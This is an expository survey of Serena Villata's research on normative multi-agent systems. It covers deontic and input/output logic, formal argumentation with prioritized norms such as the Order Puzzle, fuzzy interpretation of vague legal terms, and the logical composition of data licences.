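# Serena Villata on normative reasoning and normative multi-agent systems

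## Norms for software agents and where Villata's work on them began

Serena Villata is a computer scientist in Sophia Antipolis, near Nice. She is a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and has held public offices since 2019. Between about 2008 and 2019, part of her work dealt with rules for software agents, which are programs that pursue goals on their own and interact with other programs or with people. A normative multi-agent system is a group of such agents guided by explicit norms that they can follow or break. Villata almost always worked on these systems with co-authors, most of them from Turin, Luxembourg and Bologna.

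The work starts from the practical problem that an agent able to break a rule needs some way to work out what the rule requires in its situation and what will follow if it does something else. A program that cannot break the rule doesn't need to do this, because its designer has already left out the forbidden action. For example, a program that books its owner's train journeys can easily store the sentence "Passengers must hold a ticket", but it still has to establish that its owner is a passenger today, that a discount card is not a ticket, and that boarding without a ticket risks a fine but might be worth it in an emergency.

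### Regulative and constitutive norms

In this literature, a norm is a rule of the form "if this holds, then that ought to be (or may be) the case". Regulative norms oblige, forbid or permit. For example, passengers must hold a ticket, nobody may smoke on board, and children may travel free. Constitutive norms have the form "X counts as Y" and create the things that regulative norms are about. A banknote, for instance, is physically a piece of paper but counts as money. Villata and six co-authors, with Tina Balke as first author, use money as an example in "Norms in MAS: Definitions and Related Concepts", the opening chapter of Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013). Centuries ago only coins of certain metals counted as money, later some people's promissory notes did too, and today most money is data in a computer.

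The same chapter includes a case in which an act violates one kind of norm but is valid under the other. A church forbids its priests to marry a mixed-religion couple unless both partners promise to raise their children in the faith. A priest performs the ceremony without the promise. He has broken a regulative norm and may face a penalty, but the couple are married because the ceremony still counts as a marriage under the church's rules. An agent that kept only a list of permitted and forbidden actions would wrongly treat the marriage as void.

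### Why a norm must be breakable

On many railways, passengers can board without a ticket but risk a fine from an inspector. A metro instead has a barrier at the entrance. Researchers call the second approach regimentation, which means making a violation impossible. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan describe several ways to do this in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, the special issue that Villata (2018) edited. A designer can write the norm into the agent's decision procedure, so that every course of action it can choose complies. The surrounding system can also ignore a forbidden action, for instance by refusing to pass on a message, or undo its effects. All of these methods considerably reduce the agent's autonomy.

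Barriers also suit prohibitions much better than obligations. A barrier cannot make a customer pay for a product. The seller can only withhold the goods until the customer pays, or refuse to deal with that customer again. Balke, Villata and their co-authors point out in Andrighetto and colleagues' volume that even the metro barrier is not absolute, since a determined passenger can break it.

They go further and argue that the concept of a norm makes little sense if nobody could conceivably violate the norm. One reason is practical, since a specification that only rules out illegal behaviour gives no instructions for handling it if it happens anyway. Another is that philosophers and deontic logicians, who study the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, mostly agree that genuine norms can be violated. It would be pointless, for example, to forbid a contradiction. They add that a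 model without violations leaves out part of how an autonomous agent makes decisions. The practical reason is the strongest, while the appeal to philosophers is closer to a point about how to use the word "norm".

Sanctions also have weaknesses. Enforcers must be able to observe violations, but the agents who monitor for them make mistakes and can be influenced by others. Too few violations may be detected, or the violator may block the penalty. The 2013 chapter also cites evidence that fines may increase violations by destroying the moral incentive to comply.

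### Working out what a norm requires

Detachment is the step from a norm to an actual obligation. Suppose the norm is "if someone travels by train, they ought to hold a ticket", and the context, meaning the facts taken as given, is that Anna is travelling by train. Then Anna ought to hold a ticket. It doesn't follow that she does hold one, and in this respect reasoning with norms differs from reasoning about facts. If the context also includes the fact that she has no ticket, then the norm that passengers without a ticket ought to pay a fine applies too. Logicians call this kind of fallback a contrary-to-duty obligation. Norms and obligations also change for different reasons. Anna's obligation to hold a ticket lapses when she gets off the train, though the railway's rules stay the same.

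With one norm and undisputed facts, that is all an agent needs. Once there are exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions, it needs a way to keep track of which conclusions survive. Formal argumentation is one such way. In the version that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, the method ignores what the arguments are about and looks only at which argument attacks which. Consider three:

- A: Anna has no ticket, so she ought to pay the fine.
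- B: Anna holds a staff pass, and holders of a staff pass owe no fine.
- C: Anna's pass expired last month, so she holds no valid pass.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. The calculation starts with arguments that nothing attacks. Here that is only C, so C is in and B is out. B was A's only attacker, so A is in again, and Anna ought to pay the fine. The set {A, C} is an extension, meaning a consistent set of accepted arguments. C doesn't mention fines, but without it B would have no attacker, so B would be in and A would be out.

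Some cases have no such clear starting point. If one norm forbids smoking on the platform and another permits it, the arguments based on them attack each other, and the method can return two extensions, one for each answer. Choosing between them requires something more, such as a priority between the norms.

### The researchers around Turin and Luxembourg

Villata came to these questions through a group that Guido Boella at the University of Turin and Leendert van der Torre at the University of Luxembourg had built up. In April 2005 they and Harko Verhagen of Stockholm held an international symposium on normative multi-agent systems. Their overview of the field a year later, *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006), defines such a system as a multi-agent system together with normative systems, in which agents can decide whether to follow the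 explicitly represented norms and the normative systems specify how far agents can change them. The three rejected an older definition by Jones and Carmo, which described sets of agents whose interactions are governed by norms, because it put the agents inside the normative system and gave them no control over the norms.

They also explain why they want logic rather than just a list of constraints for each application. Obligations and prohibitions can be treated as constraints on behaviour, but permissions do not seem to fit. Permission to open a file constrains nothing, yet an access-control system has to represent it.

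By 2008 Villata was publishing from Turin's computer science department with Boella and van der Torre. Her early papers dealt with groups of agents that cooperate because they need each other, and with argumentation. *Meta-argumentation modelling I* (2009), which she wrote with Boella, Gabbay and others, used Dung's theory to model extended kinds of argumentation.

The group developed much of its common work at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long research seminars in computer science. Dagstuhl lists seminars on normative multi-agent systems in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018. Villata contributed a paper to the 2009 seminar, took part in the 2012 one and helped to organise the last two. The 2012 seminar, which had about forty invited specialists, produced the volume that opens with "Norms in MAS".

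That chapter gives three definitions of the field without trying to impose one. In the social definition, norms are patterns of behaviour that agents pass on to each other and that have a social function. A designer may set them in advance, or they may emerge. The norm-change definition is the one from 2006. In the mechanism design definition, the system has mechanisms to represent, communicate, create, modify and enforce norms, and to detect violations.

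On the strong reading of the 2006 definition, whoever builds the system must state the norms explicitly in the agents and in the system, while on the weak reading the norms need only appear in the overall specification. The chapter in Andrighetto and colleagues favours the strong reading where there is a risk of calling every specification requirement a norm, which would make the word meaningless. The weak reading can be better for someone who only wants to know whether a finished system complies. This division is sensible, but it means two researchers in the field can both speak of "norms" and have quite different software in mind.

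The companion survey *Norms and Argumentation* (Oren, Rotolo and colleagues, 2013), which Villata also co-wrote, sorts the open problems into two categories: how to argue about norms, and how norms influence arguing. Anna's fine belongs in the first category. The second includes rules of debate, such as which party in a lawsuit bears the burden of proof.

At the March 2015 seminar the organisers, Amit Chopra, van der Torre, Verhagen and Villata, set the participants to work on a reference handbook. In their seminar report, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues (2015) hoped to send it for publication within a year, but in April 2018 Villata still described it as forthcoming when she introduced journal versions of four of its chapters. The same four organisers edited the *Handbook of Normative Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues), and the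 catalogue record for a chapter by Pigozzi and Van Der Torre (2018), *Multiagent deontic logic and its challenges from a normative systems perspective*, gives 2018 as its year. At the 2015 seminar, ten years after the founding symposium, participants still had working groups on "killer applications" for norms, with candidates ranging from audit control to cybersecurity.

### Designing a system by asking who depends on whom

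Villata's first design method is for requirements engineering, the stage at which designers establish what a system must do before anyone builds it. She published several versions of the method. Boella, van der Torre and Villata wrote the 2009 workshop paper, *A Normative Multiagent Approach to Requirements Engineering*. Villata alone wrote a 32-page version for Dagstuhl, *NorMAS-RE* (2009), and, according to her publication list, the 2010 journal article with the same title as the workshop paper.

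Boella and colleagues start from Tropos, an existing method for designing agent software. Tropos uses dependence networks, diagrams in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first needs the second to reach some goal. Tropos does not include norms, and Boella and colleagues add them in stages. The designer first lists the agents with their goals and skills and draws the arrows. The designer also draws arrows for roles, which makes it possible to lay out an organisation before knowing which agents will fill it. The next stage introduces arrows that some other agent has the power to add or delete, and the last introduces obligations. For each norm and each agent, the designer records which goals the agent must achieve to comply, which goals will go unachieved if it violates the norm (the sanction), and which new goals it takes on after a violation (the contrary-to-duty obligation).

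The diagram shows which coalitions can exist. A coalition here is a group in which every member contributes something and gets something out of it. It is vulnerable if someone could break it by deleting an arrow, and potential if it would exist only once someone added an arrow.

The worked example is a grid, a network of computers that share storage and processing power. Node n1 needs n2 to save a file called comp.log, n2 needs n3 to run mining.mat, and n3 needs n1 to save satellite.jpg. No two of these nodes could trade on their own. For example, n2 does something for n1 but gets nothing back from it directly. The three together are a coalition because they form a ring in which each node both gives and receives help.

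The designer then adds a norm, backed by a sanction, under which n2 owes it to n1 to run mining.mat with the highest priority. If n2 complies, the obligation disappears, and the arrow for comp.log and the coalition remain. If n2 defaults, the sanction deletes that arrow, which breaks the ring and ends the coalition of three.

The paper describes the sanction in this example as the loss of a goal of the agent that had the obligation. But the deleted arrow is n1's reliance on n2, so the immediate loss falls on n1, the node that n2 let down. Node n2 suffers only indirectly, because breaking the ring leaves n3 without a coalition to run files for. The formalism allows sanctions that target n2 more directly, such as deleting n2's own arrow to n3, which would also break the ring.

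A second ring, n4, n5 and n6, has a fallback instead of a sanction. Node n4 must share the results of running a file called dataJune.mat with n5 or, if it fails to do so, with n6. A violation changes who must receive the results, but the coalition survives. In general, a coalition must include both an obligation and the arrow that serves as its sanction, or neither. It must include exactly one of a primary obligation and its fallback. These constraints let a designer see, before writing any code, whether a particular breach would dissolve a coalition or only rearrange it.

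Boella and colleagues also expect norms to make the diagrams smaller. A buyer depends on a seller for a book, and the seller depends on the buyer for the money. Once the two have obligations to deliver and to pay, Boella and colleagues redraw the network so that each party depends only on itself not to violate its obligation. They consider this network much simpler, with the same concepts. This is only partly convincing, because the new diagram makes the duties easier to find but no longer has an arrow showing that the buyer goes without a book if the seller defaults.

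The method is not meant for every kind of software. A compiler, for example, has no identifiable stakeholders whose dependencies a designer could draw. The workshop version did not yet include prohibitions in the networks or a way to check that a finished model is consistent. The support for the method consists of worked examples, with no trial by working engineers. The designer puts each obligation into the diagram by hand. The networks show what happens to a coalition once n2 has a duty to n1, but they do not derive that duty from a general norm and a context, or determine what n2 should do if it owes the same priority to somebody else.

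## Deriving obligations and settling conflicts between norms

To derive duties like n2's in the grid example, a program needs a procedure that takes norms and a context and returns obligations. *Abstract Normative Systems* (Colombo Tosatto, Boella, van der Torre and Villata, 2012) describes a family of these procedures.

### Norms as arrows in a graph

The family comes from input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000. In this logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a situation (the input) and x is what ought to be the case in that situation (the output). In an abstract normative system, each pair is an arrow in a graph whose nodes are statements and their negations. The context is a set of nodes. To find out what is obligatory, a program starts from the context and follows the arrows.

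Colombo Tosatto and colleagues use regulations for cottages as an example. A cottage ought to have no fence, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a fence, and if there is a fence, it ought to be white. One arrow leads from the fact that there is a dog to an obligation to have a fence. This step is factual detachment, because it starts from a fact. A second arrow leads from that obligation to an obligation to have a white fence. This step is deontic detachment, because it starts from an obligation.

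Procedures differ in whether they allow this chaining, whether they allow reasoning by cases, and whether they include facts from the context among the obligations. These three yes-or-no choices give eight procedures. Suppose that cottage owners ought to have an identity card, that people who don't own a cottage ought to have one too, and that anyone with a card ought to carry it. If the context leaves open whether Anna owns a cottage, the simplest procedure derives no obligation for her. With reasoning by cases, she ought to have a card, since one of the first two norms applies either way. If the procedure also allows chaining, she ought to carry it.

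When the context contains both a cottage and a dog, the arrows in the graph lead both to a fence and to no fence. The program then finds the largest sets of norms that give consistent results and returns one set of obligations for each. Here one set requires no fence and the other requires a white fence, and nothing in the graph ranks one above the other.

The program's output also depends on what "consistent" means. Suppose the cottage has no dog but already has a fence. If the obligations only have to be consistent with each other, the program returns both "no fence" and "white fence", and an inspector can see the violation. If they must also be consistent with the facts, it returns only "white fence", which is more useful to an owner who cannot remove the fence and wants to know what to do now.

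### When one obligation can trigger another

Chaining is useful for planning. An owner who has to build a fence should buy white paint before the fence is up, but a program without deontic detachment would not derive the need for it until the fence was built.

Simple chaining of obligations goes wrong when the first obligation will not be met. In an example Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. Simple chaining still leads from "he ought to go" to "he ought to tell them", and if he told them, the neighbours would wait for help that never arrives.

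The stricter consistency check avoids this. "He ought to go" contradicts the fact that he isn't going, so the program sets that norm aside and the chain never starts, leaving only the obligation not to tell them. But Colombo Tosatto and colleagues show that this protection fails if someone adds the seemingly harmless shortcut "he ought to tell them", which merely joins the first two norms. The program then returns a second set of obligations in which he ought to tell them. A designer therefore cannot safely compress a chain of norms into a single norm to save time.

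Another remedy is to keep the two obligations together as "he ought to go and tell" and never derive "he ought to tell" alone. Xavier Parent and van der Torre built an input/output logic around this rule, and *Cumulative Aggregation* applies the 2012 framework to that logic. The paper also notes that the framework covers only fragments of the standard input/output logics. The framework's only logical connective is negation, so a norm cannot have two conditions joined by "and".

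### Keeping facts apart from obligations

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor had proposed a system for legal argument in 2013. It is based on ASPIC+, a general framework for building arguments out of rules and settling the conflicts between them. A year later, van der Torre and Villata, in *An ASPIC-based legal argumentation framework for deontic reasoning*, worked out which rules of derivation it satisfies, leaving attacks between arguments aside at first. They found four:

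- Identity: every fact in the input is also in the output.
- Strengthening of the input: adding information never removes a conclusion.
- Factual detachment, as in the step from the dog to the fence.
- Deontic detachment, as in the step from the obligatory fence to a white one.

This combination is common in default logic, which deals with rules such as "birds normally fly", but van der Torre and Villata say that it is rare in normative reasoning. In default logic the output is a set of beliefs, and it is reasonable to believe the facts one started with. But if the output is a set of obligations, identity makes every fact obligatory, so someone who is smoking would be obliged to smoke. Prakken and Sartor avoided this by treating "people are forbidden from smoking" as an ordinary statement. That works for a single example, but nothing in the logic marks the statement as being about an obligation,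 and they had themselves suggested adding an operator later.

The 2014 system adds an operator, O, and counts only statements marked with it as obligations. This stops facts from becoming obligatory, but it also stops chaining. For example, given the fact a and the norms "if a, then b is obligatory" and "if b, then c is obligatory", the first norm gives Ob. The second applies only if b itself holds, and Ob only means that b ought to be true, so Oc no longer follows. Van der Torre and Villata restore chaining in a second version, where either b or Ob satisfies the condition. They do not choose between the versions, because deontic logicians disagree about whether to accept deontic detachment.

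Van der Torre and Villata also add permissions and apply the extended system to a smoking law. Parliament has enacted three norms: people in a closed space ought not to smoke, the first norm does not apply in private spaces, and people who need to smoke for medical reasons are permitted to. John, Mary and Tom are all in closed spaces. John ought not to smoke. Tom's space is private, so the argument against his smoking fails because its norm doesn't apply to him. Mary has a medical need, so one norm forbids her to smoke and another permits it. A lawyer would treat the permission as an exception, but the system has no priorities between norms, and van der Torre and Villata left preferences to later work.

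### Three ways to obey three officers

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren, van der Torre and Villata, 2017; journal version 2019) adds priorities by giving each arrow in the graph a number, with higher numbers for more important norms. The numbered graph and its context form a hierarchical abstract normative system.

The main example is the Order Puzzle, which comes from the philosopher John Horty. Corporal O'Reilly has three superiors, and it is winter.

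- The Captain (priority 1) orders that the heat be on in winter.
- The Major (priority 2) orders that the window be closed in winter.
- The Colonel (priority 3) orders that the window be open whenever the heat is on.

O'Reilly cannot obey all three. Each of the procedures that Liao and colleagues compare breaks a different order.

Greedy repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition already holds, skipping any that would cause a contradiction. At the start the only fact is winter, so the Colonel's order is not yet triggered. The Major outranks the Captain, so Greedy first derives the obligation to close the window, then the obligation to turn on the heat. The second obligation triggers the Colonel's order, but Greedy skips that order because it conflicts with closing the window. The final obligations are to have the heat on and the window closed, which violates the order of the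 highest-ranking officer.

Reduction begins with a guess about the final answer. It takes every norm that the guess would trigger, removes the conditions, and runs Greedy on what is left. The guess counts as an answer only if Greedy returns the same result. A guess of heat on and window open triggers all three orders. Without their conditions, they are "window open" (3), "window closed" (2) and "heat on" (1). Greedy accepts the first, rejects the second and accepts the third, which matches the guess. A guess of heat on and window closed triggers the same orders, but it fails because Greedy again returns an open window. No other guess works, so O'Reilly ought to have the heat on and the window open, which breaks the Major's order.

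Optimization goes down the ranking and keeps each norm that can be added without a contradiction, whether or not its condition holds yet. It keeps the Colonel's order, which requires nothing while the heat is off, and then the Major's, which requires a closed window. It rejects the Captain's order to turn on the heat, because the Colonel's order would then require an open window. O'Reilly's only obligation is to keep the window closed. He breaks the Captain's order, the least important of the three.

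For a chain of command, Optimization seems the best of these, since O'Reilly can satisfy the two senior officers by leaving the heat off. Greedy looks worse in a second example with the same structure, which Liao, Oren and colleagues (2016) take from Jörg Hansen as their test case in *Prioritized Norms and Defaults in Formal Argumentation*, the conference paper that preceded the journal article. A guest's mother says not to drive after drinking (3), a close friend asks the guest to drive to the party (2), and an acquaintance asks the guest to have a drink there (1). Under Greedy, the guest should drink and drive. Under Reduction, the guest should drink and not drive. Under Optimization, the guest's only obligation is to drive, and Liao, Oren and colleagues find Hansen's case for leaving out the drink convincing.

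Optimization can be too cautious, however. Suppose the Captain wants heat in winter (1), the Major wants the window closed whenever the heat is on (2), and the Colonel wants it open whenever the heat is on (3). Turning on the heat would make the two senior orders clash, so Optimization drops the Captain's order and returns no obligations. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid breaking a senior order. But if the Colonel's order is meant to override the Major's, there is no good reason to drop the Captain's.

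Reduction has a different weakness in that it may return several answers or none. Liao and colleagues give a set of six norms with no answer. In outline, accepting a statement c sets off a chain that ends in a higher-ranked norm for not-c. Rejecting c blocks that chain, so nothing opposes c and it has to be accepted. An agent using Reduction needs a separate instruction for such cases.

### From ranked norms to reasons

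The paper mainly aims to reproduce the three procedures in formal argumentation, where an argument is a path through the graph that starts from a fact. In the Order Puzzle, the argument "winter, so heat, so window open" conflicts with "winter, so window closed". Only the norms come with priorities, and there are two common ways to derive priorities between arguments from them.

Under the weakest-link principle, an argument is as strong as its lowest-ranked norm. The path to the open window uses norms ranked 1 and 3, so its strength is 1. The path to the closed window has strength 2 and defeats it. Under the last-link principle, only the final norm counts, so the path to the open window has strength 3 and defeats the other, which has strength 2. The paper's version of weakest link first excludes any norms that the two arguments share. Otherwise, two paths that both begin with the Captain's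 order would tie at 1, however important their later norms were.

Liao and colleagues prove that these matches hold in general when no two norms have the same priority. Their proof uses stable extensions. A stable extension is a set of arguments that do not defeat each other but together defeat every argument outside the set. Weakest link then gives exactly the obligations that Greedy gives, and last link gives exactly the answers that Reduction gives, even when there are several answers or none. Young, Modgil and Rodrigues had already proved a result similar to the one for Greedy, for the prioritised default logic on which Greedy is based, and *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) develops that line of work.

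Weakest link alone is not enough to obtain Optimization. No order requires the heat to be off, so nothing attacks the argument "winter, so heat", and it would be accepted. The paper therefore adds defeats. When the closed-window argument defeats the path to the open window, it also defeats the weakest step on that path, which is the Captain's order.

These results matter for an agent that must explain its decisions. If a building-control program uses Reduction and opens the window, it can justify this by showing the path from winter to heat to open window, and adding that the argument for closing the window was defeated because the Colonel outranks the Major. The proof guarantees that this explanation correctly accounts for the answer, even if the program computed the answer another way. Liao and colleagues expect an implemented system to help people understand which norms they should follow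 and why, but they did not build one or test explanations on users.

Explanations for Optimization are less satisfactory. In the example where the two senior orders clash, both conflicting arguments depend on the Captain's order, so neither can be used to reject it. The paper adds an auxiliary argument that has no content and only defeats other arguments. A user who asked why the heat was off would need a different explanation, such as that turning it on would have forced O'Reilly to disobey either the Major or the Colonel.

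According to the paper, computing Reduction and Optimization through stable extensions takes a lot of computation for large sets of norms, while Greedy is efficient. For Optimization at least, much of that computation comes from using arguments. Its original form needs only one pass down the ranking, with a consistency check at each norm. A practical system could compute the obligations directly and build arguments only when somebody asks for a reason.

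### What later work found

Pardo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation*, distinguish two readings of priority. It can be prescriptive, meaning the order in which to apply the rules, or descriptive, meaning how desirable it is to apply a rule. Under Greedy, the corporal disobeys the Colonel because Greedy uses the prescriptive reading, while last link uses the descriptive one. Military rank surely fits the descriptive reading better, since a colonel expects to be obeyed over a major regardless of whose order the corporal considers first.

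The obligations Greedy derives can also change while an agent is fulfilling them. At first, O'Reilly ought to turn on the heat and close the window. He turns on the heat, adds that fact to the context and runs the procedure again. The Colonel's order now applies from the start and has the highest priority, so O'Reilly ought to open the window. Pardo and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that weakest link violates an axiom of Dung's, under which turning accepted conclusions into facts should not change the conclusions. Prakken and others reject the axiom, arguing that a confirmed conclusion may rightly defeat more than an uncertain one. That is a good reply for beliefs, but it is much less convincing here, because O'Reilly has learned nothing new and has only done what the procedure required.

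If O'Reilly had first closed the window and recorded that in the context as a fact, he would have no obligation to open it, since none of the three procedures returns an obligation that contradicts the context. The context must therefore contain only things the agent cannot change, which excludes a closed window that O'Reilly could easily open.

Pardo and colleagues point out that the choice between weakest and last link matters only if obligations can be chained. Without chaining, each argument contains a single norm, which is both its weakest and its last. In the first version of the 2014 system, the Colonel's order would stay inactive until the heat was on. O'Reilly would start with only the Captain's and the Major's orders, which do not conflict, and would face a conflict only after turning on the heat.

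Liao and colleagues also show that Greedy and weakest link can give different answers when norms can have equal priority. In the puzzle's terms, their counterexample has two captains and two majors. One captain wants the heat on and the other wants the window open. One major wants the window closed whenever the heat is on, and the other wants the heat off whenever the window is open. Greedy applies one captain's order and then the major's order that it triggers, so the result is either heat on and window closed, or window open and heat off. Weakest link allows both answers and a third, heat on and window open, which disobeys both majors.

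*Modular Orders on Defaults in Formal Argumentation* (Pardo Ventura and Strasser, 2024) identifies and addresses problems in the earlier translations and extends the analysis to rankings with ties. In *Weakest Link in Formal Argumentation* (2023), Chen, Pardo and colleagues had tried a version of weakest link that looks ahead to later steps. The same team replaced it in 2025 because it could accept an argument without accepting the steps that argument rests on. They also proved that when there are ties, simple weakest link, which does not ignore shared norms, includes every answer of prioritised default logic, though it may add others. The 2025 paper left open the problem of finding an attack rule that gives exactly the right answers.

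That paper also proves that no such rule can make defeat between two arguments depend only on the norms in them, as most people would expect. In the example of the captains and majors, if the second major's order is removed, Greedy can start with "window open" and then turn on the heat, so heat on and window open becomes a legitimate answer. To allow it, the argument for the open window must be able to defeat "heat, so window closed". Removing the first major's order instead requires the mirror-image defeat. If defeat depended only on the norms in the two arguments, both defeats would still hold when all four orders are in force, and they would allow the answer that disobeys both majors. So where norms tie, an agent using Greedy may be unable to justify its choice by comparing two arguments alone, and may have to mention a norm that appears in neither.

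### Permissions and the source of the numbers

Liao and colleagues limited the 2019 system to obligations because permissions make the procedures considerably more complex. Their 2016 version used permissive norms to reproduce Optimization, but that method did not reject every argument it should have, so they replaced it with the added defeats. As a result, neither the 2014 system nor the 2019 one can fully represent Mary's case. The 2014 system can express her medical permission but cannot rank it above the smoking ban, while the 2019 system ranks norms but has no permissions. A designer also could not write the exception into the 2019 system's ban as "in a closed space and without a medical need", because each norm there has only one condition.

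Someone has to set the priorities before any of the procedures can start. In the Order Puzzle they follow from military rank, but two orders from the same colonel would still need different priority numbers. Law has several grounds for preferring one norm to another, including which authority issued it, how recent it is and how specific it is, and these grounds can conflict. Whoever sets the priorities has to combine them into a single ranking, and a mistake in that ranking will carry over into the obligations the procedures derive.

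Liao and colleagues want designers to choose among the three procedures by looking at how each behaves in the intended application, and do not present any of them as the right logic for norms. The Order Puzzle is a strong reason not to choose Greedy for a system in which senior orders must hold whenever possible, even though Greedy requires the least computation when done through arguments and gives a single answer when there are no ties.

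## Interpreting vague norms and checking compliance

The procedures for deriving obligations start from plain facts, such as that it is winter or that there is a dog. Many legal conditions are less clear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A lorry is obviously a vehicle and a pair of shoes isn't, but people can reasonably disagree about an electric scooter. Legal theorists say that such a term has an open texture, meaning that it has a core of clear cases and a disputed edge. Lawmakers cannot settle every disputed case in advance because some will involve things nobody has invented yet.

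### Measuring how far a norm applies

In *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation*, da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues (2017) treat a vague term as a graded category, to which a thing can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. Six of the seven authors, all except Villata, had introduced the model earlier that year in *Combining fuzzy logic and formal argumentation for legal interpretation*. The method for weighing the arguments comes from a 2011 paper by da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata.

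Each category has one or more prototypes, which are typical examples of it. To find out how far something belongs, a program compares it with a prototype:

similarity = shared features ÷ (shared features + distinctive features)

A distinctive feature belongs to only one of the two things being compared. Designers can give important features more weight. If a norm has several conditions, the degree to which it applies can be that of its least satisfied condition.

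The prototypes can also change with the norm's purpose. A moped is a sensible prototype of a vehicle if the park's ban is meant to protect pedestrians, but a lorry might be better if the ban is meant to protect the lawns. The scooter will be less similar to the lorry than to the moped.

As an illustration, suppose a volunteer first-aider wants to ride an electric scooter into the park. One norm forbids people to ride vehicles there, and another permits emergency workers to ride. The scooter and the prototype vehicle share 8 features and have 2 distinctive ones, so their similarity is 8/10, or 0.8. The volunteer and the prototype emergency worker share 3 features and have 2 distinctive ones, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Each argument has one premise and one prototype. If degrees are combined by taking their minimum, the argument against riding has strength 0.8 and the argument for it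 has strength 0.6.

The two conclusions contradict each other. In this model, such an attack succeeds only if the attacker is at least as strong as its target, so the ban defeats the permission, but the permission does not defeat the ban. A program's acceptance of an argument cannot exceed the argument's own strength or 1 minus the acceptance of its most accepted defeater. The limit for the permission is therefore 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The program's acceptance of the permission starts at 0.6 and moves halfway to the limit at each step, through 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 towards 0.2. Its acceptance of the ban stays at 0.8.

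The choice of combination rule affects the result. The formula for an argument's strength counts the same degree twice here, once for the premise and once for the rule that the premise activates. The minimum of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8, but the model also allows multiplication, which gives strengths of 0.64 for the ban and 0.36 for the permission. The limit for the permission is then 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, which equals its own strength, so the ban no longer weakens it.

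### A test case from Italian law

A 2004 Italian law allowed medically assisted reproduction only in cases of sterility or infertility. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues consider a couple who can conceive but who both carry a serious genetic disease, so their children would live only a few years. Assisted reproduction would let them detect the disease in advance. Official guidelines equated sterility with infertility and defined both mainly as a failure to conceive after 12 to 24 months. But another Italian law permitted abortion when a severe foetal anomaly endangered the woman's health, which gives some support to a broader reading of the terms.

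The model has three arguments:

1. The law offers the couple no solution and they carry the disease, so their child will not have a reasonable life expectancy.
2. The couple can have children, so they are not sterile. If their child can also expect a reasonable life, they may not use the techniques.
3. If the couple may use the techniques, and they enjoy psychological well-being, the law has solved their reproduction problem.

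The first argument attacks the second, the second attacks the third, and the third attacks the first. Their strengths are 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The second argument's strength comes from comparing the couple with a prototype fertile couple, with four shared features and six distinctive ones. The third's comes from a comparison with a prototype of well-being, with four shared features and sixteen distinctive ones. The program then calculates acceptance degrees of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three arguments.

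This greatly weakens the case for refusing the couple, but it doesn't establish that they should have access. The second argument serves to prevent eugenic selection and the third serves the health of mother and child, and their results are equal. The calculation also counts the third argument's attack on the first, although under the paper's own definition an argument of strength 0.2 should not defeat one of strength 1. Without that attack, the results would be 1, 0 and 0.2, so the third argument would score higher than the second. In 2015 Italy's Constitutional Court declared the restriction unconstitutional.

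Someone has to choose the features, weights and prototypes, and the model gives little guidance on how. The prototype fertile couple has children who live past 50, so a couple with no difficulty conceiving scores only 0.4 for being able to have children. Many lawyers would object to that score, but it does not affect the published result, which would be the same for any value from 0.2 upwards. The result does depend on the 0.2 score for well-being, and the paper does not name the sixteen differences behind that score.

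Da Costa Pereira and colleagues take a norm's purpose to be the one that any rational interpreter would assign, but in hard cases lawyers often disagree about that purpose. The model is probably most useful for showing the parties exactly which choice they are arguing over. It doesn't make the choice for them, and a court that must answer yes or no would still need a threshold.

### Combining data licences

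Villata's work on compliance mostly treats conditions as either true or false. Part of it concerns what data licences allow when they are combined, because a query on the Web of Data, a network of linked public datasets, can return records from several datasets with different licences. Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues surveyed 235 of these datasets in *One License to Compose Them All* (2013). They found that 221 had a licence, but about 95% of the licence links led only to text for human readers.

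*Licenses Compatibility and Composition in the Web of Data* (Villata and Gandon, 2012) described an earlier method, which compared licences using tables of compatible terms. The method was strict and would not, for example, combine a licence that prohibits commercial use with one that doesn't mention it. *A deontic logic semantics for licenses composition in the web of data* (Rotolo, Villata and Gandon, 2013) used a logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions instead. Governatori and colleagues then showed how to run a logic of this kind on SPINdle, an existing reasoning program.

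Each licence becomes a set of defeasible rules, which stronger rules can override. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. A permission is a "defeater", a rule that can block a prohibition but cannot create an obligation. The combined licence includes an obligation if any original licence imposes it, and a permission only if at least one licence grants it and no other prohibits the act. Governatori and colleagues recommend this approach because a combined licence that dropped an obligation, or permitted something one licence prohibits, would lead users to breach one of the original licences.

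The table applies this to the paper's encodings of two real licences, the UK's Open Government Licence and the Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use and derivative works (CC BY-NC-ND).

| Term | Open Government Licence | CC BY-NC-ND | Combined licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the source | required | required | required |
| Publish and distribute | permitted | not mentioned | permitted |
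| Share | not mentioned | permitted | permitted |
| Use commercially | permitted | prohibited | no conclusion |
| Make derivative works | permitted | prohibited | no conclusion |

In the last two rows, the permission and the prohibition block each other because neither has priority, so the combined licence doesn't mention commercial use. A user who assumes that anything a licence doesn't forbid is allowed could then breach the Creative Commons licence through commercial use. Software could prevent this by treating every missing permission as a refusal, or a designer could rank prohibitions above permissions so that both prohibitions appear in the result.

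The paper's own example adds a third licence, the Open Database License, which requires adapted data to be released under similar terms. SPINdle combined the three licences in 14 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run with a query, but Governatori and colleagues report no comparison with lawyers' readings of the same licences.

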